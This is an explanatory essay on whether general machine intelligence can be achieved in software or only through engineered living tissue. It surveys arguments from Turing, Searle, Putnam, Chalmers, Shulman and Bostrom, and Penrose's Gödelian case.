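# Can machine intelligence be built in software or by genetic engineering? The arguments and the evidence

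## The question and the terms it needs

Machine intelligence is the ability of an artificial system to learn and solve problems. Since the 1950s engineers have pursued it mostly by writing or training programs for digital computers. Some philosophers and neuroscientists doubt that programs can ever produce a machine as capable as a person, partly because of what brains are made of. If thought depends on the chemistry of living cells, a thinking machine may also have to be made of living cells, and genetic engineers or laboratories that grow neurons would have to make it.

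People often confuse three questions in this dispute. Can a program be intelligent at all, given as much time and computing power as it needs? Can it be intelligent using an affordable amount of hardware and electricity? And is engineered living tissue another way to build intelligence? Answering one does not settle all three. The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that no program by itself is sufficient for thinking, an objection that does not depend on the cost of computing. Mazviita Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, takes no side on whether the brain computes and bases her argument on cost. She concludes that human-like intelligence on digital hardware is not feasible, and that synthetic biology, the engineering of living systems, is the only feasible route to it, though unrealistic for now. Success with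 living tissue would not rule out software, since both could work.

### Intelligence, understanding and consciousness

General intelligence means the ability to learn and solve a wide range of unfamiliar problems, and it is judged by what a system can do. The range matters because a pocket calculator outdoes every human at arithmetic but can do nothing else. Unfamiliarity matters because a program could pass an examination by storing the answers. Some authors use a stricter definition. Park (2026), in *Position*, a paper on memory in language models, requires human-level ability to learn, reason and apply knowledge across all cognitive tasks and domains. A dog has some general intelligence under the first definition but falls far short of Park's.

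Judging machines by performance goes back to Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden human and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is the machine. Typing hides skin, voice and strength, so only intellectual abilities count. Turing conceded that a machine might lose because it thinks so differently from a human, but he argued that this objection doesn't matter if some machine can win. Losing is therefore weak evidence that a machine can't think, and general intelligence in the sense above does not require passing for human.

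A system has understanding if it grasps what its symbols mean. In Park's example, a person who has learned the rules for moving the beads on an abacus can work out that 17 × 6 is 102 without knowing what a number is. Searle separates performance from understanding in the same way with his Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese handles Chinese writing by following rules in English.

Consciousness means having experiences, such as the pain of a toothache. Feeling that pain does not solve a problem. A chess program solves problems by finding winning moves, but hardly anyone thinks it has experiences.

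These distinctions affect what an argument establishes. Chirimuuta counts consciousness and understanding as part of human-like AGI (artificial general intelligence). She also allows that artificial networks may someday have, or may already have, an "alien form of information processing" that people might want to call intelligence. So her conclusion about human-like AGI doesn't rule out general intelligence in software, if intelligence is measured by performance.

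### What counts as a machine

The most familiar kind of machine is a program running on ordinary computers. Specially built chips also count, such as neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate some features of nervous systems. So do neurons grown in a laboratory dish and wired to electrodes. An organism genetically altered to change its abilities can also be called a machine, though this stretches the word more. Searle counted brains as machines, and thought that only brains and machines with equivalent causal powers could think.

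Turing found that living tissue made "machine" hard to define. He wanted to admit every engineering technique, including methods so experimental that the builders cannot explain how their machine works, but to exclude human beings born in the usual way. He then considered a person whom biologists had reared from a single skin cell. Turing wrote that this would be a feat deserving the highest praise, but that nobody would be inclined to call it constructing a thinking machine. He therefore admitted only digital computers, which suited his purpose but would settle the question about living tissue by definition.

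A gene-edited human is a doubtful case for much the same reason. No engineer designed the process by which an embryo develops into an intelligent person, and someone who edits some of its genes alters that process without knowing how to produce the rest of it. The result is also a person, not an artefact. Engineers who grew a working brain to their own design would have a much better claim to have built something. Altered animals and tissue cultures fall between these two cases, with no sharp dividing line. Gene editing in humans is still relevant evidence, because it can show how changes to neural tissue affect ability.

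### Neurons and artificial neural networks

A neuron is a cell specialised for signalling. Its branching fibres, the dendrites, collect input from other cells, and one long fibre, the axon, carries output away. When enough input arrives within a short time, the voltage across the cell's membrane reverses for about a millisecond. This pulse, called a spike or action potential, travels down the axon. Edgar Adrian, who recorded spikes in the 1920s, found that they are all-or-none. A stronger stimulus produces more spikes per second but does not make them larger.

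The axon ends at a synapse, a junction with another neuron. At most synapses, the spike triggers the release of a chemical, a neurotransmitter, which drifts across a narrow gap and binds to proteins on the next cell, making that cell more or less likely to fire. At some, current passes directly between the cells. Learning depends largely on changes in the strength of synapses. A good deal of other chemical signalling happens inside and between cells. Chirimuuta, drawing on work by the neuroscientists Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin, describes most of the brain's signalling as local chemistry that uses little energy, with spikes, which use more, reserved for messages that must travel far and arrive on time. Glia, the brain's other main class of cells, take part in the chemical signalling but do not fire spikes.

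The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, and human perception, language and planning rely on it. Birds have a differently arranged region, the pallium, in the corresponding place.

An artificial neural network is a mathematical structure that borrows from this picture. Each of its units takes in numbers x₁, x₂, … xₙ from other units and computes one number:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

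The weights w correspond to synapse strengths, b shifts the threshold, and f is a simple fixed function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The weights and thresholds are the network's parameters. Training means giving the network examples, measuring how far its output is from the right one, and adjusting every parameter slightly to reduce the error. As Park notes, one or two examples barely change the parameters, and the changes build up over a very large body of text.

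Artificial neural networks take from the brain the idea of many simple units linked by connections of differing strength, and they learn by changing those strengths. Most leave out the spikes, and a unit's output roughly represents a rate of firing. They also leave out the transmitters, the glia and the chemistry inside the cell. Chirimuuta thinks this matters because synapses change through chemical processes, and artificial networks learn at very different rates from animals. Her point is a reason not to treat such a network as a copy of a brain, but it does not establish what the network can or cannot do, since a system may solve a problem by means that no animal uses.

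### Algorithms and Turing machines

An algorithm is a procedure that somebody could follow by rote. Logicians call this an effective method, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) lists the standard conditions for one. The method consists of finitely many exact instructions. Followed without error, it produces its result in finitely many steps. A human being could in principle carry it out with pencil and paper, without insight or ingenuity. Long multiplication meets all these conditions.

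In 1936 Turing described an imaginary device that reduces such work to its simplest steps. A Turing machine has a paper tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol from a finite list. It reads one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of internal states. For each pairing of state and symbol, a fixed table determines what the machine writes, which way it moves along the tape and which state comes next. Turing modelled it on a person doing sums. According to the older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he assumed that such a person can recognise only a limited number of symbols, can take in only a limited stretch of paper at once, and passes through a finite number of relevant states of mind. He also showed that one machine, the universal Turing machine, can do the work of any other if its tape holds a description of that machine. Ordinary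 computers follow the same principle, with the program as the description.

The Church–Turing thesis, which the logician Alonzo Church and Turing put forward independently, is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. On the usual view, nobody can prove it outright because "effective" is an informal notion. But the evidence for it is strong, since every attempt to define "effective" exactly, however different the starting point, has led to the same class of mathematical functions.

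The Church–Turing thesis concerns what a person can do by following rules. People often take it to mean that a computer can do whatever a brain can, which is a much broader claim. Piccinini (2011), in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, separates the mathematical thesis, which the original arguments support, from a physical one, roughly that a Turing machine can compute whatever any physical process can. An argument that a computer could reproduce a brain needs the physical version, which the arguments of 1936 do not support. Physicists and computer scientists do work with the physical version; Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, uses it to connect the theory of computation with physics. In 1950 Turing claimed that a digital computer could mimic any machine that moves in jumps between distinct states. He added that strictly speaking there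 are no such machines, since "everything really moves continuously". People disagree about how far one can treat a brain as if it moved in jumps.

### Medium independence and multiple realization

The substrate of a process is the physical material it runs in, such as living neurons or silicon chips. Morse code does not depend on any particular substrate. Short and long flashes of a lamp can carry a message, and so can short and long tones or written marks. Only the difference in length matters, not the colour of the lamp or the pitch of the tone.

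The philosopher John Haugeland named this property medium independence in 1985. A process is medium independent if any material with enough distinguishable states can carry it out. In *Two senses of medium independence*, Williams (2025) recounts Haugeland's example of chess played between rooftop penthouses, with thirty-two radio-controlled helicopters as pieces and sixty-four roofs as squares. This would still be chess, but billiards played the same way would not be billiards, because the size, shape and texture of the balls matter to the game. Haugeland suggested that brain cells and electronic circuits might be two media for equivalent systems. Park describes the corresponding premise, substrate independence, as the view that higher cognitive functions arise from computational operations and not from any specific material.

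Multiple realization is a weaker property than medium independence. It means that physically different mechanisms produce the same function or mental ability. The usual example is a mousetrap, which can catch a mouse with a spring or with glue. But every mousetrap has to act on a mouse, which limits what it can be made of. Gualtiero Piccinini writes in *Information Processing, Computation, and Medium Independence*, on The Brains Blog, that medium-independent processes are also multiply realizable, apart from some odd cases, but that multiply realizable processes need not be medium-independent.

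The difference between the two matters for evidence from animals. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, gives memory as a candidate, since humans rely on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, and bees on the very differently built mushroom bodies. If that is right, memory has evolved in two ways, though some philosophers doubt that such cases survive close inspection. Both ways use living neurons, so somebody who thinks neurons are necessary can accept the finding. How far it should move anyone else depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the finding is if neurons are necessary with how probable it is if they are not.

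Brains have features of both examples. A train of spikes looks like Morse code, a pattern that almost anything could carry. At the synapse, the spikes release molecules that must fit the proteins that receive them, which is more like a mousetrap. Defenders of medium independence reply that the chemistry is only how brains happen to implement a computation that other materials could implement differently.

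### Possible in principle and feasible in practice

Turing claimed that one digital computer can do the work of all the others, "considerations of speed apart". Speed can matter a great deal, however. The truth-table method in logic, for example, checks whether a formula is true under every assignment of true and false to its variables, so a formula with n variables has 2ⁿ rows to check. Ten variables make 1,024 rows, which a person could check by hand in an afternoon. With a hundred variables, a computer checking a billion rows a second would take about 40 trillion years. The method is still a valid algorithm, because it would eventually give the right answer.

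The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) distinguishes two limits on machines. A laptop would take decades to do what a supercomputer does in minutes, while a calculator cannot do some of what a laptop does even in principle. Haugeland treated the choice of material as a matter of convenience, once it can support the right structure. Chirimuuta considers that convenience central. She points out that nobody could build one of Charles Babbage's mechanical computers big and fast enough to run a modern word processor, although nothing in the theory of computation forbids it. Her test for practical medium independence is whether a description that accounts for all of a system's known abilities could feasibly run in a fundamentally different material.

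Judgments of feasibility are less stable than judgments of possibility, because better hardware or a better method can overturn them. Programs now settle many logical formulas with thousands of variables because they do not check every row of the truth table. Similarly, if simulating every molecule in a brain took too much computation, that would rule out one way of building intelligence in software, but another way might need less.

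### Storms and calculations

A computer simulating a storm stores numbers for pressure, wind and rainfall and updates them by the laws of physics, but it produces no rain, however accurate the numbers are. Searle used this comparison against the idea that a program could think. He argued that confusing a simulation with the real thing is the same mistake for cognition as for fires and rainstorms.

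By contrast, simulating a calculation can also perform it. Suppose a program imitates a pocket calculator down to the state of every switch, and a user enters 17 × 6. The imitation displays 102. Nobody would object that this is only a simulated 102, because multiplying consists in getting from some symbols to others according to a rule, and the program has done that. Unlike being wet, which depends on water, arithmetic is medium independent. Piccinini adds that a Dell computer simulating an Apple computes the same function but has a different design and goes through different steps, so it duplicates the Apple only in the function it computes.

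The dispute over software is largely about whether thinking is more like calculation or more like a storm. Judged by performance, thinking seems much like calculation, because a correct proof, diagnosis or chess move is as good from a simulated reasoner as from any other. That leaves open whether anyone can write the program or pay to run it. Feeling seems more like the storm. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. One can agree with him and still expect a program to solve any problem a person can.

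## The case that software can be generally intelligent

According to the software view, a program on non-living hardware can reach general intelligence. Its supporters appeal mainly to the universality of computers, the idea that a mental state is defined by its role, a thought experiment in which engineers replace a brain's neurons one at a time, and the fact that evolution produced intelligence without a plan. The first three arguments, if sound, establish only that such a program is possible, while the argument from evolution bears on whether anybody is likely to build one.

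### The universality of computers

1. A digital computer can calculate the course of any physical process as accurately as anybody needs.
2. A brain is a physical system, and everything an intelligent person says and does results from physical processes in the brain and body.
3. Therefore a digital computer with the right program can calculate what a person would say and do.

A computer that sent its results to a loudspeaker or a robot would then perform as well as the person, and performance is the measure of general intelligence.

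The argument depends on the physical Church–Turing thesis, because the original thesis covers only rote procedures, and nobody has shown that neurons follow one. The philosopher Jack Copeland gave the name "Church–Turing fallacy" to the mistake of inferring, from the original thesis and the fact that the mind is a mechanism, that a Turing machine can simulate the mind. Piccinini, in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, suggests that the mathematician John von Neumann was perhaps the first to make this mistake. A Turing machine can reproduce the activity of neurons if that activity is a computation, but whether it is one is disputed.

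The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computation in physical systems separates a modest physical thesis from a bold one. The modest thesis is that a Turing machine can compute any function that people could compute with a physical device they can build, set to a chosen input, read without error and run again. Every computer built so far fits this thesis. The bold thesis is that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process. The universality argument needs something close to the bold thesis, because a brain is not a device that somebody sets to a chosen input to find the value of a known function. But how closely a computer can approximate a process depends on how the system behaves, how much people know about it, which simplifications they accept, and how much computing time and memory they have. The first premise is therefore not a general law, and its supporters have to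 defend it for brains in particular.

The claim that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process might fail in two ways. First, some processes, such as the decay of atoms, seem to be truly random, and no Turing machine would produce the exact sequence of events. But a computer with a source of random numbers can produce a sequence of the same kind, which is enough for a simulation. Second, physical quantities may vary continuously, in which case no Turing machine could compute most of their exact values. Theorists have defined neural networks that can compute things no Turing machine can, by using connection strengths of unlimited precision. But nobody could run such a network reliably, and the brain is unlikely to have unlimited precision because it is warm and full of electrical and chemical noise.

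Turing answered a simpler version of this worry in 1950. The nervous system is continuous, and a small error in the size of an impulse reaching a neuron may make a large difference to the outgoing impulse. The objection was that a machine that jumps between distinct states therefore cannot mimic it. Turing compared the brain with a differential analyser, a calculating machine that worked with continuously varying quantities. Its answers were slightly inexact, and a digital computer could not predict them digit for digit. But if asked for the value of π, the computer could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. An interrogator would then find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

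Turing's reply supports a kind of imitation in which the digital computer gives the right sort of answer, but not the one this analyser would have given on this occasion. Likewise, a simulated brain might choose tea where the original chose coffee. It could not reliably predict one person's life, but it would be no less intelligent, provided its errors stayed within the range of things the original might have done.

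Even opponents of the software view often accept that a computer could simulate the brain. Searle thought this obvious, and denied only that running the program would give the computer a mind. But the argument does not show how much computing the simulation would take. *Computation and the Brain* describes a Turing machine as able to mimic a brain in a very abstract sense, given perhaps infinite time. The argument also does not help anyone find the program. Turing once wrote a small program that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the next. He used it to argue that people cannot rule out laws of behaviour merely because they have failed to find them, but it also suggests that nobody could recover a program for human thought just by watching humans.

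### What makes a mental state the state it is

The universality argument treats the brain like any other physical process, while a second argument concerns minds in particular. In *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967 under another title, the philosopher Hilary Putnam (1975) argued against the theory that pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain. If the theory were right, mammals, reptiles and octopuses would all have to be in the same physical-chemical state whenever they were in pain, and no creature incapable of pain could be in that state. The theory also requires a matching brain state for every other mental state, so a single exception, such as hunger with a different chemistry in octopuses and mammals, would refute it. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that there was one.

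He proposed instead that pain is a functional state, meaning a state defined by its causes and effects. He made this precise with a probabilistic automaton, which is similar to a Turing machine. A table lists the probability of each next state and each movement for every combination of internal state and sensory input. For example, an imaginary animal might have two states, A and B. In state A, the sight of water makes it drink and switch to state B with probability 0.9. In state B, it ignores water and has a one-in-ten chance each hour of returning to A. State A plays roughly the role of thirst. The table does not specify whether A is a concentration of salt, a pattern of neural spikes or a number in a computer's memory.

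The argument for software then runs as follows:

1. A state is a particular mental state, such as a belief or a desire, because of its role among the senses, behaviour and other mental states.
2. States of physically different systems, including computers, can play the same roles.
3. Therefore a computer can have the mental states that make a person intelligent.

Putnam supported the first premise by pointing to how people attribute such states. People call an animal thirsty only if it looks for water and stops once it has drunk. Similar behaviour in two animals is a reason to suspect a similar functional organisation, but a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical details. Putnam conceded that evolution might have arrived at the same physical basis for pain everywhere, since octopus and mammal eyes are nearly identical in structure although they evolved from different kinds of cells.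 But he considered this hypothesis ambitious.

Block and Fodor (1972), in *What Psychological States are Not*, offered three kinds of evidence that physically different systems can share mental states. First, different parts of the brain can serve the same function, as when a child with an early brain injury comes to use the right half of the brain for language instead of the left. Second, distantly related species may have evolved similar psychologies independently, as they have evolved similar body shapes. Third, if psychological terms can apply to machines, somebody could probably build a machine that resembled an animal psychologically but not physiologically.

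Fodor (1974) explained in *Special Sciences* why this should not be surprising. Gresham's law in economics, the rule that bad money drives out good, covers payments in shell beads, banknotes and signed cheques. These have no interesting physical properties in common, so a physicist's description of all of them would be a useless list, but the law still holds. Fodor expected psychology to have similar laws, which would apply to suitable machines as well as to organisms.

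The main weakness is in the second premise. The octopus and the injured child both rely on living neurons, so neither is evidence that a computer would suffice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on multiple realizability notes that the mere possibility of a second physical basis is enough to refute the identity of mental states with brain states, but an engineer needs a particular second basis that works. Only the example of machines doesn't involve neurons, and there Block and Fodor asserted what seemed likely to them. Fodor acknowledged this when he wrote that the old idea of reducing every science to physics was "at the mercy of progress in the field of computer simulation", so programmers would have to carry out the experiment he needed.

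Block and Fodor also rejected Putnam's account of the mind as an automaton. A person has lasting beliefs and desires as well as passing sensations and thoughts, and they saw no plausible way for a table of machine states to distinguish the lasting states from the passing ones. Block went further in *Troubles with Functionalism* and argued that functionalism, the general view that mental states are functional states, has the same problems as the theories it replaced.

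A supporter of software can accept much of this, because general intelligence does not require a mind organised like a human's. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagined Martians who behave just as people do, write for human journals and make films that humans enjoy. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work by very different mechanisms. It would be odd to conclude that the Martians had never been intelligent. A program might also work very differently from a human mind and solve the same problems.

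### Replacing neurons one at a time

The neuron replacement argument needs no theory of mental states. Suppose a surgeon replaces one neuron in a woman's brain with a tiny device that responds to every input exactly as the neuron would have. The neighbouring cells receive the same signals at the same moments, so they and the cells beyond them fire as they would have. Her muscles therefore receive the same commands, and she says the same words and solves the same problems. The same reasoning applies when the surgeon replaces a second neuron, because it does not depend on what the rest of the brain is made of. After some 86 billion replacements, she has no living neurons and is as intelligent as before.

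Suppose that each device in the woman's skull is a small digital computer. If we ignore speed, one large computer can do the work of many small ones, so a single program could do the work of all the devices. If that program received the same signals from the senses and sent the same commands to the muscles, it would match the woman's abilities.

The argument depends on whether engineers could make such a device. Besides sending spikes, a neuron exchanges chemical signals with other cells and changes its synapses with experience. A device that matched only the spikes a neuron sends today might leave the woman able to hold a conversation but unable to remember it.

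Chemistry matters most at the start of the operation, when the neighbours are alive and the device has to supply them with real molecules. Two artificial neurons can pass the same message by wire, so the finished brain would need the information the molecules carried, at the right times, but not the molecules. This is a good reply to the objection that silicon cannot release a neurotransmitter, but only if the device can calculate what the molecules would have done. The argument therefore relies on the same premise as universality, applied to a cell instead of a whole brain. If only a living cell could do the job, each replacement would have to be another living neuron.

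Carl Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, write that computer models have been impressively successful at predicting the activity of individual neurons, but may still have subtle flaws that matter. No real device would be perfect, but brains already cope with dying cells and unreliable signals, so a device would only have to keep its errors within that natural variation. Independent errors would tend to cancel out, but an error shared by every device would not. If every device ignored the same hormone, the woman might show no change after a thousand replacements but a serious change after ten billion.

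Philosophers mostly use the story to argue about consciousness. In 2026 the Indian news outlet NDTV reported a version by the Oxford philosopher Stephen Law, who asks whether you would notice your consciousness fading as machines replaced your neurons. He compares the change to fitting a new carburettor, which can be made of anything as long as it delivers petrol and air to the engine. But what the woman says she notices is behaviour, and if the devices work, she will say that nothing has changed, even if her experience has gone.

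The philosopher David Chalmers offered a further argument in the 1990s to close this gap. If experience disappeared during the replacement, it would vanish either all at once or gradually. A sudden loss would mean that exchanging a single neuron switched off a whole mind, which he found hard to believe. In a gradual loss, the woman would at some point see a dull pink while sincerely insisting that she saw bright red, even though her reasoning was intact. Chalmers thought it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about her own experience, and concluded that experience would survive. Searle imagined the opposite outcome, in which a patient's consciousness shrinks away while his voice keeps reporting that all is well.

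Chalmers's conclusion therefore needs a premise about self-knowledge that the behavioural argument doesn't need. *Causal Topology* (2019), a post on the blog Logos con carne, quotes a footnote in which he makes a narrower claim elsewhere, that his argument for explaining the mind by computation most directly supports a claim about "cognitive processes and behavior". Somebody who rejects his view of experience can still accept that the woman would go on solving problems, which is all the software view requires.

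### Evolution

None of this gives engineers a reason to expect success soon. The argument from evolution is meant to. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, compared intelligence with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the reasoning in steps:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, human intelligence is not extremely hard for evolution to produce.
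3. If it is not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably produce it before long.

The claim that engineers can do what evolution did needs its own support. Shulman and Bostrom point out that it rests on optimism about human ingenuity, and that someone with enough of that optimism would not need evolution as evidence. One way to support it is to have computers repeat evolution with genetic algorithms, programs that vary a population of candidate solutions and keep the best. Turing similarly proposed writing a simple "child" program and educating it, with changes to the program in place of mutations and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped this would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change that might fix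 it.

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing it would take to repeat evolution in a straightforward way. They put the number of neurons in the world's insects at about 10²⁴ and allowed 10²⁵ for all animals. Simulating that many neurons through a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed the model neurons are, though the least demanding models they list would take closer to 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10¹⁶. Engineers could skip much of this, such as the evolution of metabolism and of defences against parasites. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether that would cut the computation by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵, but they doubted it would be enough.

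The claim that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve has a more basic problem. Suppose that intelligent life arises on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the planets that have life. The inhabitants of such a planet would still find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence arose almost everywhere, because planets where it did not arise have no observers. The fact that humans evolved therefore seems equally probable on both hypotheses, which gives a likelihood ratio of one and no evidence either way.

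Philosophers disagree about whether that is the right way to reason, and Shulman and Bostrom compare two rival rules. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of the group of observers you belong to. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, you should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under self-sampling, heads is a hundred times as likely as tails, because if the coin landed tails, only one person in a hundred would be in such a room. Under self-indication, heads and tails are equally likely, because tails also produces a hundred times as many people, which cancels that effect.

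Self-sampling, applied to evolution, gives the sceptical answer above. Self-indication makes easy evolution 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as probable as the alternative, because easy evolution would produce that many more observers like us. This would rescue the argument, but the same rule makes it certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, as long as one gives that idea any chance at all. Many people would sooner doubt the rule than accept that conclusion without astronomical evidence.

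For those who prefer self-sampling, Shulman and Bostrom look for evidence that the selection effect cannot explain. Observers are bound to find that their own ancestors evolved whatever intelligence requires, but not that other lineages did the same. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Yet octopuses, crows and elephants all came to learn, remember and use tools. This counts against the idea that evolution needed extraordinary luck to get from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals.

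Luck could still have played a part elsewhere in the evolution of intelligence. In a set of slides, Shulman lists three possibilities: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, the step from crow or chimpanzee to human is hard, or the common ancestor had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. The absence of a second human-level species is weak evidence that the last step is hard, since the first such species may prevent others from evolving by taking over the planet.

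If intelligent life evolves on a planet only after several very improbable steps, those steps tend to be spread evenly over the time the planet is habitable, with a similar gap left at the end. The Earth will probably remain habitable for about another billion years. That suggests there were at most a handful of such steps, with probably no more than one in the six million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split. But any one of those steps could still have been extremely improbable.

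The possibility that neurons themselves were the lucky step matters most for the choice between software and living tissue. All these animals have nervous systems, so comparing them cannot show how hard nervous systems were to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom consider it unlikely, though not absurd, that the design of early neurons was extraordinarily hard to find. If it was, a laboratory that grows neurons gets the solution ready-made, while a programmer has to work it out. The evolution of intelligent animals shows that living tissue can be intelligent. The same conclusion about software also requires that another material can do what neurons do, and support for that has to come from the other arguments.

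### The claim about size

Even a sound argument that an intelligent program is possible would not show how to find one. Many who hold the software view now add that training will find one if the network is large enough. They claim that a network's general intelligence grows with its number of parameters, as long as the training examples and computing power grow too, and that this will continue up to the human level and beyond. None of the four arguments implies this trend.

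Turing made an early version of part of this case. He attributed the narrow range of machine behaviour to a lack of storage, and guessed that about a billion binary digits would be enough for his imitation game. He also wondered whether minds resemble a nuclear pile, in which a disturbance dies away below a critical size and grows without limit above it. He offered this comparison as suggestive and said it was not a convincing argument.

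Park rejects the claim about size. He argues that language models learn gradually, much as people acquire habits, whereas long-term planning and symbolic reasoning depend on a kind of memory that can store an event after it happens once. He thinks more of the same training would not supply this memory, so he proposes adding an artificial version, which would itself be software.

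## Arguments that no program can match a human mind

Park thinks that better software could overcome the weakness he describes. Supporters of the mathematical-limit view think that no improvement would be enough, because of a mathematical result. Some of them argue that no program can match human thought. Others allow that such a program may exist but argue that nobody could find it in a reasonable time.

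### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof so exact that a computer could check every proof. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved his first incompleteness theorem, which covers every formal system F that includes a modest amount of arithmetic. The proof has four main steps:

1. Give every formula and every proof its own number. A claim about proofs, such as "this formula has a proof in F", then becomes a claim about numbers, which F can express.
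2. Construct a sentence, G(F), that is true exactly when no number encodes a proof of G(F) in F. In effect, G(F) means "F does not prove this sentence".
3. Suppose F did prove G(F). Some number would encode the proof, and since F can check any particular proof, F would also prove that G(F) has one. That contradicts G(F), so F would be inconsistent.
4. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G(F). Since this is what G(F) asserts, G(F) is true.

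In 1961 the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from this theorem that no machine can match a human mind. Suppose a program could prove everything a human mathematician can. Any program that generates theorems is equivalent to some formal system F. The program can't prove G(F), but the mathematician can see that it is true, so the program doesn't match her. The physicist Roger Penrose defended a version of this argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

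But the theorem establishes only a conditional: if F is consistent, then G(F) is true. Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that F can prove that conditional too. To do better than F, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent, and a program that matched her would be extremely complicated. Putnam (1995), in a review of *Shadows of the Mind*, imagines its code filling a volume the size of the New York telephone book. She might be certain of every rule she uses, and the program might generate exactly those rules, without anyone being able to tell this from the code. Then the program could match her even though she couldn't see that G(F) is true.

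Penrose replied in his book that we could check F piece by piece and see that each axiom is true and each rule valid, since it would be strange if mathematicians relied on a rule they couldn't justify. Chalmers answered that F might be a simulation of a whole brain. Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be about as complicated as the brain process itself.

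Penrose (1996) accepted that an algorithm of this kind was logically possible but thought it far-fetched. It would have to be right about questions that go beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and those questions made no difference to whether our ancestors survived. He suggested that natural selection had favoured a general quality of understanding instead. Those who think software can match the mind can say the same, since a general ability to reason could have evolved for other purposes and later proved useful in set theory. Penrose's point about selection does not rule out that this ability is a program.

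### Do we know that our own reasoning is sound?

Another of Penrose's arguments does not require anyone to inspect F. A mathematician supposes that F captures all her methods of proof. She trusts her methods, so under this supposition F is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. Then F′, which is F plus the statement "F captures my methods", must also be sound, so G(F′) is true. She has worked this out using only her methods and the supposition, which are all that F′ contains, so F′ should be able to prove G(F′) too. But F′ cannot prove G(F′), which is a contradiction, so F does not capture her methods. The same reasoning applies to any other formal system.

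Chalmers found no quick refutation of this argument, but concluded that its faulty premise is that she knows her methods to be sound. Any reasoner, whether or not he is a program, will contradict himself if he is certain that he never believes a contradiction, draws the obvious consequences of his beliefs, and knows what he believes. A construction like Gödel's produces a sentence equivalent to "I do not believe this sentence". The reasoner argues that if he believed it, he would know that he believed it, and so would believe a contradiction. He is certain that he never does that, so he concludes that he doesn't believe the sentence. But this conclusion is equivalent to the sentence, so he now believes it and has contradicted himself.

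Penrose replied that the contradiction arises only because the reasoner may make assertions about any subject. He imagined an oracle that asserts every true statement of the form "this Turing machine never halts" and nothing else. The oracle can trust itself without contradiction, because the sentence that causes the problem, "I never assert this sentence", does not have that form. He is right about the oracle, but the oracle is not a program. If the reasoner is a program, the sentence does have that form, since it amounts to the claim that a search through the program's output will never find it. The contradiction then returns, and one can avoid it by denying either that mathematicians are programs or that they know with certainty that their methods are sound. Penrose's argument gives no reason to prefer one denial to the other.

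Mathematicians have been wrong about their methods before, as when Gottlob Frege's attempt to give mathematics a logical foundation turned out to be inconsistent. Penrose answers that such errors are correctable, and that he is concerned with what mathematicians could see in principle. Putnam objects that this replaces the mathematician with an idealised one. A real mathematician's output contains inconsistencies, and a program that revised its conclusions as she does would not be the kind that Gödel's theorem covers. Penrose allowed that it might seem "not unreasonable" that real mathematicians are entirely computational while their ideal is not, though he found it puzzling that they come so close to that ideal. If we judge intelligence by performance, a machine only has to match real mathematicians.

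In *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, the logician Feferman agrees with Penrose that a computational model of the mind is extremely implausible, but says that the Gödelian argument does nothing to strengthen his own view. His reason is that mathematicians find proofs by a mixture of rules of thumb, insight and inspiration, rather than by searching mechanically through every possible proof. That is a claim about how people work, and the mathematical results of present AI systems are a better test of whether programs can do mathematics without insight, or have it.

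In a 1951 lecture that Feferman quotes, Gödel drew the more cautious conclusion that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable. Nobody has ruled out the second possibility.

The argument still has defenders. Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Minding the gap between artificial and human computers*, cites mathematicians' proofs of theorems that lie outside the logic of artificial computers, and calls for a new kind of computing. The familiar examples of unprovable theorems don't support such a strong claim. Goodstein's theorem, about certain sequences of whole numbers, is unprovable in the usual axioms of arithmetic, but mathematicians prove it in set theory. Set theory is also a formal system, so a computer can check the proof.

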